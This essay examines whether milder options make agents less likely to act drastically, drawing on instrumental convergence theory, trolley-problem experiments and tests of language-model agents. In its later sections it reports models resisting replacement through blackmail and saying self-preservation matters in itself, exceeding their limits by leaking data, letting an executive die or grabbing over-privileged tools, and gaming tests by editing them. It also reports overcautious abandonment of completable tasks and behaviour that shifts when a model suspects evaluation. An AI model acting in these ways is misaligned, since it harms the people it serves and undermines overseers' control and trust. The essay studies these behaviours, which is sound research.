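Even an agent that estimates everything correctly may do something drastic because of what it wants. Nick Bostrom argues that agents with very different goals would have reason to pursue the same means, including survival, resources, better technology and keeping their goals unchanged. He calls this *instrumental convergence* and takes it as a reason to think the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine is an existential catastrophe. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the argument by asking what an expected-utility agent would choose if its desires were random.

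Gallow's first objection to the argument is that resources may not be worth pursuing, even if they would be useful to an agent. Whether they are worth pursuing depends on the agent's other options. For example, it would be useful to be a billionaire, but most people don't try to become one because the attempt would require sacrifices and probably fail.

In Gallow's model, the agent assigns a value to every way the world could turn out. These values are independent, with the same average and an equal chance of being above or below it by any given amount. Given any two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Given three or more, it is more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. An option with many possible results tends to have an expected utility closer to the average, so it is less likely to be the best or worst. In Gallow's illustration, the most predictable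 of three options has about a 38% chance of being chosen, and the others have 33% and 29%.

Agents with random desires also tend to choose acts that give them more choices later. Suppose an agent can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others. If each of the ten prizes is equally likely to be its favourite, it waits 90% of the time. For a similar reason, such agents tend to keep their present desires, since changing them would commit them to whatever their new desires favoured. But they don't necessarily try to survive. If an agent could either stay safe, which would end the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lived, it would probably play, because playing leads to more choices.

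Gallow concludes that these tendencies support Bostrom's fear only weakly. Killing all humans might leave the agent with fewer choices, since other people's actions often force new decisions on us. It might also leave much to chance, because the plan would depend on how people fought back. And even if a tendency makes an act more likely, the act may still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

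This is a good answer to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, but it is less reassuring about drastic acts in general. If an agent with random desires can only kill everyone or do nothing, Gallow's result gives a 50% chance that it kills everyone. With n options, Gallow proves that each has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of being chosen. For ten options that minimum is about 0.2%, which is high for an act that would kill everyone.

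In the model, the result also depends on which options one adds. If ten options leave the same amount to chance and the agent's desires follow the same normal distribution for every outcome, each option has a 10% chance of being chosen. Adding eight mild options to a choice between one drastic act and doing nothing therefore cuts the chance of the drastic act from 50% to 10%, while adding eight drastic options raises the chance of some drastic act from 50% to 90%. Readers shouldn't take these figures literally, because Gallow's model treats the agent's desires about any two outcomes as independent, however similar the outcomes are. Evacuating the valley by eight slightly different bus routes would count as eight separate mild options, although hardly any real agent would care about the route.

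## Experiments on how added options change people's moral choices

An expected-utility agent that prefers doing nothing to killing someone keeps that preference when other options become available, but people may not. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), the philosopher Peter Unger, defending consequentialism, claimed that people who refuse to kill one person to save six will often change their minds if they also have intermediate ways of saving the six.

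Unger's example is a variant of the trolley problem. An empty trolley is rolling towards six trapped people, and the only way to stop it is to send a very heavy man on roller skates into its path by remote control, which would kill him. Unger expected most people to say one should do nothing. He then added two options. The first diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills three people, and the second derails it in a collision that kills two passengers in another trolley. With these options added, he expected people to prefer sending the skater over doing nothing. He trusted this second judgment more because he thought the extra options lead people to think harder about how to minimize harm to innocent people.

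### Three experiments with a heavy man

In *When killing the heavy man seems right*, Wiegmann and Meyer (2015) tested Unger's claim on people from a British online database. In the first experiment, 300 people each read one case in Unger's own wording. Wiegmann and Meyer excluded 56 of them for giving no judgment, failing a simple logic question or finishing in under 40 seconds.

Even with only two options, 83% chose to send the skater, which left little room for an increase. Wiegmann and Meyer suspected that Unger's wording favoured this answer by stating how many people each option would save and kill. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment that supports their suspicion. With no added options, the odds that people would sacrifice one person to save five were nearly 20 times higher when the description gave all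 the consequences of both acts.

In their second experiment, Wiegmann and Meyer gave a new case to another 300 people and excluded 39 of them. A runaway train is heading for nine railway workers. In the two-option version, an employee called Carl can push a heavy worker off a bridge to stop the train, or do nothing. In the six-option version, he can also open a trapdoor that drops two workers in front of the train, make it collide with a train carrying three people, block it with an empty train that runs over four on the way, or divert it onto a track where it kills five.

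In the third experiment, 200 people judged both the two-option and the six-option case, in one order or the other. Wiegmann and Meyer excluded 31 of them. The table shows how people answered the first case they saw.

| Experiment and number of options | People | Killed the heavy man | Did nothing | Chose another killing | Killed him, among those who did that or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
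| First, two options | 84 | 83% | 17% | – | 83% |
| First, four options | 80 | 75% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 91% |
| Second, two options | 82 | 56% | 44% | – | 56% |
| Second, six options | 86 | 52% | 17% | 30% | 75% |
| Third, two options | 85 | 29% | 71% | – | 29% |
| Third, six options | 84 | 71% | 14% | 14% | 83% |

Wiegmann and Meyer based their test on the last column. The increase was statistically significant in the second experiment (p = 0.02) and the third (p < 0.001), but not in the first (p = 0.18).

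In the third experiment, the case people saw first also influenced their answers to the second. When pushing the man was the only alternative to doing nothing, 74% of people who had already seen the six-option case approved of it, compared with 29% of those who saw the two-option case first. Seeing the two-option case first had a weaker effect on answers to the six-option case. Among people who chose between pushing and doing nothing in the six-option case, 56% favoured pushing if they had seen the two-option case first, compared with 83% if they had not.

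### Whether people changed their rankings

These results may not violate menu independence, even though people seemed more likely to prefer pushing to doing nothing when they had more options. The last column can rise even if nobody's ranking changes. For example, someone might be willing to press a button to drop two workers onto the track but unable to bring herself to push one. She ranks the trapdoor first, doing nothing second and pushing last. With two options she does nothing, so she is counted in the last column as preferring inaction. With six she opens the trapdoor, so she is left out of that column.

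People like her could explain the whole result of the second experiment. The share who pushed the man fell only slightly, from 56% to 52%. The share who did nothing fell by 27 percentage points, and 30% chose one of the added killings. The first experiment has the same pattern.

Rath and colleagues define independence for choice frequencies as the requirement that adding options not change the odds between two existing ones. The results of the second experiment violate independence, because the odds of pushing against doing nothing rose from 46:36 to 45:15. But a group's choices can violate independence even if every member has a fixed ranking of the options. Such a group can't violate *regularity*, the weaker requirement that adding an option never increase the share of people who choose an existing one.

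The third experiment does violate regularity, since the share who favoured pushing rose from 29% with two options to 71% with six. But Wiegmann and Meyer had also changed the question in the two-option case. They now described pushing as the only way to save the nine and asked whether Carl should do it, while in the six-option case they still asked which option he should choose. The wording may matter a great deal, because 56% had favoured pushing in the second experiment, when the two-option case listed both options. Support for pushing in the six-option case also rose between the experiments, from 52% to 71%, although Wiegmann and Meyer mention no change to that case.

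Better evidence comes from the 85 people who saw the two-option case first and then the six-option case. Only 25 of them said that Carl should push the man, but 40 chose pushing when they had six options, so at least 15 people rejected it and then chose it. Some of them may have been consistent, because someone who thinks pushing is permitted but not required could deny that Carl should do it and still pick it from a list. Probably not all 15 reasoned this way, but the experiment can't rule out that they did.

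### Permission, and the judgments of philosophers

Asking everyone to judge the same act avoids the problem that some people choose a different option. In one survey, 468 undergraduates judged whether it was morally permissible to push a very large man off a footbridge to save five people. When the only alternative was doing nothing, 41.8% said it was permissible. When there were three more options, each of which would kill more than one person, a majority did.

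Wiegmann, Joachim Horvath and Meyer tested Unger's claim on lay people and expert moral philosophers in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* (2020). Adding options raised the ratings for pushing the man, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the lay people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) had similarly found that changing the order of paired moral dilemmas shifted philosophers' answers at least as much as other people's.

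These findings count against the *expertise defence*, the claim that philosophers' training protects their judgments about cases from irrelevant influences. In *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, Horvath (2022) calls such expertise "largely a myth". But philosophers may resist some influences better than others. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) described a man who can save five swimmers from a shark by diverting it towards a fisherman. Lay people agreed more that he should do this when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. The wording had no significant effect on philosophers.

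### When an added option makes pushing look worse

Unger's explanation suggests that extra options should generally make people more willing to push the man. In an experiment with 168 students at Northwestern University, the effect depended on which option was added. The students rated their approval of each option in a trolley case on a scale from −3 to +3. Pushing a man off a bridge would kill him, and doing nothing would kill five people. Some students also rated diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill two people, and others rated diverting it onto a track where it would kill four.

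With only two options, pushing had an average rating of −0.70 and doing nothing had 0.19. Students disapproved of pushing more strongly if they could also divert the trolley towards two people. If the diversion would kill four, they disapproved of pushing less strongly, and the rating for doing nothing fell to −0.86. The pattern resembles the *similarity effect* in consumer choice, in which a new product takes most of its buyers from the product it most resembles. Diverting the trolley towards two people is close to pushing, which kills one, and diverting it towards four is close to doing nothing, which lets five die.

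Some of the changes in rating are easy to justify. Approval of diverting the trolley towards two people fell from 1.07 to −0.95 when the students could also push the man. A utilitarian would make the same change, because diverting the trolley is the best option until pushing becomes available. But pushing kills the fewest people in every set that includes it, so a utilitarian has no reason to think less of it when a diversion is added, and neither does someone who thinks pushing is always wrong. The result is also hard for Unger to explain, since the students who could kill two people instead of one had just as much reason to think about the numbers as those who could kill four.

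### Options that nobody should choose

Adding an option that resembles an existing one but is plainly worse can make people more likely to choose the existing one. This is called the *attraction effect*, and the added option is called a *decoy*. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, tested the effect on plans for rescuing people after a hurricane.

| Plan | Chance of success | People saved if it succeeds | Expected number saved |
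|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25 | 10 |
| B | 30% | 33 | 9.9 |
| Decoy for A | 40% | 22 | 8.8 |
| Decoy for B | 25% | 33 | 8.25 |

Hao and Lewis recruited 60 students and analysed the answers of 51. For each of ten sets of figures, participants chose twice from A, B and a decoy, once with the decoy for A and once with the decoy for B. Both choices had three options, so the number of options could not explain a difference between them.

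Most people chose the same plan both times. Of the switches between A and B, 84% favoured the plan that beat the decoy when the decoy was worse in one respect and equal in the other, as in the table. The figure was 76% when the decoy was worse in both respects. It should have been about half if the decoys had no influence. Hao and Lewis found such reversals in other kinds of decisions too, including some where people weighed things that are hard to express in numbers, such as a prisoner's motive for a robbery.

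*Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) notes that recent research has cast doubt on how widely the attraction effect occurs. Horvath and Wiegmann's study included a decoy in a case about pushing someone, and the decoy's effect on both philosophers and lay people was significant only by a lenient, one-sided test.

Hao and Lewis also doubt that the reversals are simply irrational. In a parallel experiment, 150 students chose among gambles with the same figures, and those who reversed their choices more often tended to pick gambles with higher expected values. One possible reason is that people who can't calculate an option's value exactly learn something about it from seeing that it is better than another option. The reversals between A and B also make little difference to the expected outcome, because the plans differ by only a tenth of a life in expectation. A decoy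 that changes people's choice between two nearly equal plans is much less worrying than one that leads them to accept a killing they would otherwise have refused.

### Which judgment is mistaken

Suppose someone thinks that Carl should do nothing when he has two options, but that pushing the man is better than doing nothing when he has six. Menu independence implies that at least one of these judgments is wrong, but not which one. Wiegmann and Meyer expect utilitarians to trust the six-option judgment, and opponents of utilitarianism to reply that the longer list has corrupted people's moral sense.

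Pushing looks right when Carl also has other options that would all kill more people. This seems to be a mistake. It is hard to think of a plausible moral principle by which a killing becomes more acceptable because the killer could have killed more people instead. One might object that Carl's options are part of his situation and may well be morally relevant. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) uses "framing effects" for the influence of morally irrelevant differences in how someone presents a case. In the all-or-nothing problem, the chance to save both children does seem to make it wrong to save only one. But that added option is better than the old one, while Carl's added options are all worse than pushing.

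Wiegmann and Meyer offer three possible explanations for the shift, and each has different implications for Unger's argument:

- The varying numbers of deaths may draw attention to consequences. This helps Unger only if people had been giving consequences too little weight.
- A longer list takes more effort to understand, which may encourage deliberate thinking. This is closest to Unger's own view, but deliberate thinking can also go wrong.
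- With five ways to intervene and only one way to do nothing, people may assume that the right answer is probably an intervention, and then find it hard to justify any but the least deadly. This would discredit the six-option judgment, since anyone can lengthen a list by adding more ways to kill people.

Unger could also appeal to the third experiment, where judgments about six options were more stable than judgments about two. But this stability doesn't show that the judgments were right. People who have just endorsed pushing the man may approve of it again only to avoid contradicting themselves. The lecture notes *Framing Effects* offer a more favourable explanation of such order effects, suggesting that one case may draw attention to a morally relevant feature of another. The six-option case might draw attention to the number of deaths, but it might equally distract people from the fact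 that Carl would be using a man's body to stop a train.

The experiments therefore give opponents of utilitarianism a reason to rely less on the common refusal to push, but they don't give utilitarians much reason to rely on the common willingness to push when there are more options. Horvath recommends that philosophers always argue for their judgments about cases, even when their intuitions are strong. Here they would have to argue about whether it matters how Carl causes a death, which adding options does not settle.

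### Other killings and harmless alternatives

The options that Unger added all kill someone, as do those added in the trolley experiments. Evacuating the valley is different because it gives the agent at the dam a much less harmful way to protect people. If Carl could stop the train by remote control without hurting anyone, utilitarians and their opponents would agree that he should do that and leave the heavy man alone. John Mikhail has proposed a trolley case of this kind, with one person on one side track and nobody on another. Diverting the trolley towards the person is then wrong, even for people who would allow it without the empty track.

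The added killings all lead to more deaths than pushing the man does, so they can only make pushing look mild, not make it wrong by the utilitarian comparison. An adviser who wanted approval for opening the relief channel could exploit this by listing it with plans that would flood larger villages and leaving out the evacuation. The official would have more options than in the two-row table, but might be more willing to kill the fifty villagers.

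## Experiments with language-model agents

Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. A developer can turn one into an agent by giving it a goal and some tools, such as an email account or a database, and letting it act over several steps. Researchers have put such agents in situations where a drastic act would serve their goal, and have sometimes given them a milder option. These experiments can show whether milder options make existing systems less likely to do harm. They can't test the result that an added option changes an expected-utility agent's choice only if it scores higher than the others, because that result is a theorem and nobody has shown that language models maximise expected utility.

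There is good evidence that language models don't rank options consistently. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models questions about nuclear crises, repeating each question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation comes from the random sampling that models use to produce text, but an expected-utility agent would choose at random only between options with equal expected utility. Because answers vary between runs, a single run reveals little about a model, and researchers usually report how often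 it chooses a given action.

### Blackmail or replacement

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model acted as an email agent at a fictional company. It read that an executive was about to replace it with a model that had different goals, and it found private information that it could use to blackmail him. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Qwen3-235B did so in 9%.

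Anthropic built two-option framing into the scenario. It wanted one kind of misbehaviour that it could compare across models, so it wrote the emails to suggest that only blackmail would protect the agent's goal. In the scenario, colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, the people who could overrule him were out of reach, and his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic also kept revising the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. The results show what models may do when they seem to have no other way to protect their goal, but they are a poor guide to how often models would misbehave this way in ordinary use.

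The agent had options besides blackmail. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five options: accept replacement, threaten the executive, expose him to one person, expose him to the whole company, or ask him to talk. It described asking to talk as professional but unlikely to work in the time left. The scenario thus narrowed the choice mainly by making the milder options look hopeless. Adding another option that looked equally hopeless would not change an expected-utility agent's choice, and would probably have little effect on this agent's. Models sometimes exposed the executive instead of blackmailing him, so the blackmail rates leave out some of the harm.

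According to Anthropic, the models preferred ethical means when these could achieve their goals, and turned to harmful ones when the experimenters had closed off the ethical ones. This supports the idea that agents are less likely to take drastic action when milder options are available. But Anthropic offers it as a general observation, and does not report how often the models chose harmful means in the same scenario with one workable alternative restored.

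When the study removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, no model tried blackmail. In another version, the threat remained, but the replacement had the same goals as the agent, which had no instructions to pursue any particular goal. An agent that cared only about the company's goals would then lose nothing by being replaced, so L in the earlier formula would be zero and the drastic act would not be justified at any probability. As this predicts, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero, but Claude Opus 4 still tried blackmail in 86% of runs. Some models doubted that the replacement really had the same goals, and others claimed that self-preservation was important in itself.

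The goal also mattered in a second scenario, where the agent could leak confidential designs to a competitor. When the model itself was not threatened, the leak rate ranged from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three other models. Claude Opus 4 leaked the designs in 84% of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. Changing an agent's goal can therefore have a large effect even if its options stay the same.

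In a deliberately far-fetched scenario, the agent could misuse a safety system to let the executive die. DeepSeek-R1 let the executive die in 94% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in almost none. In one run, GPT-4.5 justified this partly by claiming that the executive had left "minimal alternatives". Williams rejected much the same excuse from the captain who threatened to have twenty people shot.

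Anthropic acknowledges that real situations usually offer more alternatives than its scenarios did. It adds that the prompts put the important facts close together, which may have suggested to the models that they should use all of them. When it published the study, it knew of no such behaviour outside tests.

### A way to stop

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured what happens when an agent gets a way out. They altered the automatic tests for programming tasks so that no honest solution could pass. For example, a test might require a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. They told the agents to follow the written specification if a test contradicted it, so an agent that passed must have cheated, perhaps by editing the tests or by writing code that recognised them. This cheating is not drastic in itself, because it harms nobody in the experiment,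 but the agent faces a similar choice between failing and doing something wrong.

The instructions already told the agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, but they couldn't really stop, because the set-up required them to continue for a fixed number of turns and reported each failure to them. Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task end the run by submitting a set phrase asking for human intervention. On 349 tasks, this reduced the cheating rate of GPT-5 from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated about half the time.

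The exit is a form of deferral, like asking the person in the off-switch game. But Zhong and colleagues also told the agents when to use it, and instructions alone can have a large effect. On a different set of tasks with no exit, the two loosest of four prompts produced cheating rates above 85% for both GPT-5 and o3, while the strictest produced rates of 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

On the 349 tasks, however, switching from a loose prompt to a strict one reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. The exit then cut it by another 45 percentage points, so being able to stop probably had a separate effect. An agent that stops also has fewer attempts in which to cheat, but this is unlikely to explain much of the reduction, because allowing several attempts instead of one raised the average cheating rate across all the models only from 33% to 38%.

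The exit slightly reduced the agents' success on the original, solvable tasks. Removing options could reduce it more. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating nearly disappeared, but the agents solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them preserved their performance. This worked particularly well with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it didn't prevent other kinds of cheating. The best remedy may therefore depend on the model, since GPT-5 responded well to the exit and Claude Opus 4.1 did better with read-only tests.

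### Milder tools that agents give up on

An agent may not use a milder option even when it would work. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested eight models in 544 scenarios where such an option exists. In one, the agent has to change an employee's manager in a personnel system, and any of its six tools can do the job. Three are standard tools that go through the usual checks. The other three have far more power than the task needs, for example because they write directly to the database. Each standard tool returns a temporary error on the first call and works on the second, while the powerful tools work every time.

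The agents rarely began with a powerful tool. The five largest models did so in at most 3.3% of scenarios. After errors, however, Kimi K2.5 used one in 87% of scenarios and Qwen3.5 in 77%. Parkinson and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they rated each tool's power from 1 to 10 in its description. In the other, they instructed the agents to use no more power than necessary and, after an error, to retry the tool or try equally powerful ones. The table shows how often the five largest models completed the task without using a powerful tool.

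| Model | No remedy | Notes | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

On most models, the notes alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. With the notes, Qwen3.5 was 19.3 percentage points less likely to use one before it had tried all three standard tools, but 15.1 points more likely to use one afterwards. In a scenario about publishing an article, it originally switched to a powerful tool after one error. With the notes, it tried each standard tool once before switching to the same powerful tool. With both the notes and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool and succeeded.

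The errors were temporary, but the agents didn't know that a second call would succeed. Retrying risked little, because the powerful tool would still be available if the retry failed. An agent that cared even a little about limiting its power should therefore have retried at least once, while one that cared only about finishing had no reason to. The instruction may have made the agents care more about limiting their power. It may also have reminded them that they could retry. In Chappell's terms, the reminder would have added to the options they considered but not to the options they had.

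Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of them because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32%. Stopping at the first difficulty is safer than overriding the usual checks, but Sonnet was giving up on tasks it could have completed safely.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) proposes a general explanation for such behaviour. When agents face tight budgets, deadlines or unreliable tools, their strong directive to be helpful may lead them to put the task ahead of safety rules. The paper suggests that agents under pressure are not purely rational. Parkinson and colleagues' results for two small Qwen models fit the idea that pressure matters. The models used powerful tools in 6% to 8% of scenarios when nothing failed, and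 in 70% to 88% when the standard tools returned errors. But giving way under pressure is not necessarily irrational, because an expected-utility agent might also turn to a drastic option if the milder ones became less likely to succeed.

Pressure doesn't always have this effect either. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on impossible versions of easier tasks than on impossible versions of harder ones. Cheating may take more work in a complicated program, so an agent that is struggling with the task may also struggle to cheat.

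### Simulated nuclear crises

Models may also leave the milder options in a long list unused. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, the two sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was "Return to Start Line", which made up 6.9% of choices. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

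Payne suggests that training may have made it easier for models to escalate than to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possibility is that conceding looked like a way to lose, because every game ended with a winner. The models therefore didn't necessarily play badly by leaving eight actions unused, but their choices show that a list can include many mild options without making an agent milder.

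Deadlines may have had a stronger effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A deadline takes away the option of waiting, and a player that is losing may then see escalation as its only chance. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one, so escalating seems to have helped it win. But Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

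Models chose milder options more often in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, which asks one-off questions instead of running a game. In its escalation scenarios, a model advises a government that can refrain from escalating, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of responses. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of responses and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Models can evidently choose the mildest option on a list, and they may do so more often when it doesn't mean losing to an opponent.

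The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across the models, 31% of responses recommended a nuclear threat or strike when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues point out that the difference may be partly justified, because countries have different nuclear policies.

They also checked whether their lists left out answers the models would have preferred, by rerunning a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option and letting the models propose something else. Models took this option in 12 of 64 responses about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 arms control proposals were to cooperate on certain conditions. Across all topics, models made 40 proposals. For 28 of these, at least one of two expert reviewers thought the proposal matched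 the model's most common answer from the original list. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra option let the models add conditions to their answers, but there is little sign that it made the answers less forceful.

### A bias towards inaction

Language models don't favour intervention in every setting. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* that models facing moral dilemmas usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more strongly than human participants. The bias appeared again in their second study, with 490 participants. Every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded so that "no" favoured the opposite course. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral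 advice* adds that the models showed both biases in more naturalistic situations, while people did not.

A preference for inaction could reflect a consistent view that causing harm is worse than allowing it, which an expected-utility agent could hold. The tendency to say "no" is harder to defend, because a model with this tendency might advise against opening the dam's relief channel when asked whether to open it, and against leaving it shut when asked whether to leave it shut. A yes-or-no question is also a very narrow form of two-option framing, because it names only one of the options.

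Differences between the experiments could explain why these findings seem to conflict with the high rates of blackmail. In the moral dilemmas the models were judging what to do, while in Anthropic's scenarios they had a goal of their own and would fail if they did nothing. The experiments also used different models. A model that gives cautious advice may therefore not be equally cautious as an agent.

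Researchers sometimes create a forced choice by removing the option of not answering. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet occasionally declined to judge a dilemma on the ground that an AI has no moral preferences. The researchers then asked them to choose one of the options. This let them compare the models with people who had answered the same questions, but it made some of the recorded answers second choices, given only after a model had declined to answer. Jensen and colleagues instead counted refusals as results and found that they were rare.

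### Adding an option or giving a hint

If an agent does less harm when it has a milder option, it may prefer that option. But it may also infer from the offer that somebody expects trouble, wants it to use the option, and may be watching. An agent can infer the same things from an instruction that adds no options. For example, when Anthropic added rules to the prompt against using personal affairs as leverage and disclosing confidential information, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and the rate at which it leaked designs fell from 96% to 75%.

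Separating the effect of an extra option from that of an instruction would require comparing four versions of a scenario: one with the option, one with the instruction, one with both and one with neither. Zhong and colleagues introduced their exit together with an instruction to use it, so they did not test the option alone. Parkinson and colleagues included the milder tools in every version, so they tested only the effects of information and instructions.

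However, Parkinson and colleagues did include a useful control, in which some agents got notes about each tool's typical response time in the same format as the notes about its power. These irrelevant notes did not make any model clearly less likely to use a powerful tool too early, and they raised DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of doing so from 18.6% to 30.7%. A test of an added option needs a similar control, such as an extra option that is useless to the agent, because any change to a prompt may affect what a model does.

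Mentioning an option that the agent already has may affect its choice too. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Nuclear force was already on the list of options, but the share of responses that recommended threatening or using it rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. Since the two additions always appeared together, the threat to the country's survival may have caused the increase.

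Aditya and Gerson investigate why models take suspicious actions. They consider changing the prompt the most effective way to test an explanation, but warn that it is hard to know what a change to the prompt affects. In one of their scenarios, Kimi K2.5 has to improve a company's email to investors and finds a document showing that the main client uses the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model can improve the email, refuse, or add a warning for the investors. It added a warning in 65% of runs, although refusing would have been a milder way to avoid misleading them.

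Removing the ethical content from the document reduced this rate to 35%, which suggests that ethical concerns mattered. But the rate also depended on who would receive the email, ranging from 88% for the company's board to 11% for landlords. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, but lowered the rate once Aditya and Gerson had removed several other reasons for concern. An added option might also appear to have no effect in one scenario but make a difference in another.

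Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are in a test. In 500 further runs of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or in real use before it acted. The model concluded that the situation was real in 21.4% of runs, and tried blackmail in 55.1% of these. It concluded that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% of runs, and tried blackmail in 6.5% of these. Tests may therefore underestimate how often models would misbehave in real use. But Anthropic could not control what the model concluded, and a model already inclined to blackmail may have been more likely to call the situation real. Anthropic also cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what led to its decision.

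Aditya and Gerson found that Kimi K2.5, by contrast, behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned that it might be in a test. They distinguish *simulation awareness*, which is noticing that a situation seems artificial, from *evaluation awareness*, which is working out what a test measures and changing behaviour to influence the result. A model with only simulation awareness has no clear way to manipulate the test.

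Adding an option could give such a model the missing information. If a scenario includes a conspicuous way to alert a human, the model may infer that the researchers are testing whether it will do so. It might then alert someone in the test but not in real use, making the option look more effective than it is. Researchers can make this less likely by including the milder option among the agent's ordinary tools without drawing attention to it. Parkinson and colleagues did this in the version with no notes or instruction, and most of the larger models completed fewer than one in five tasks without a powerful tool.
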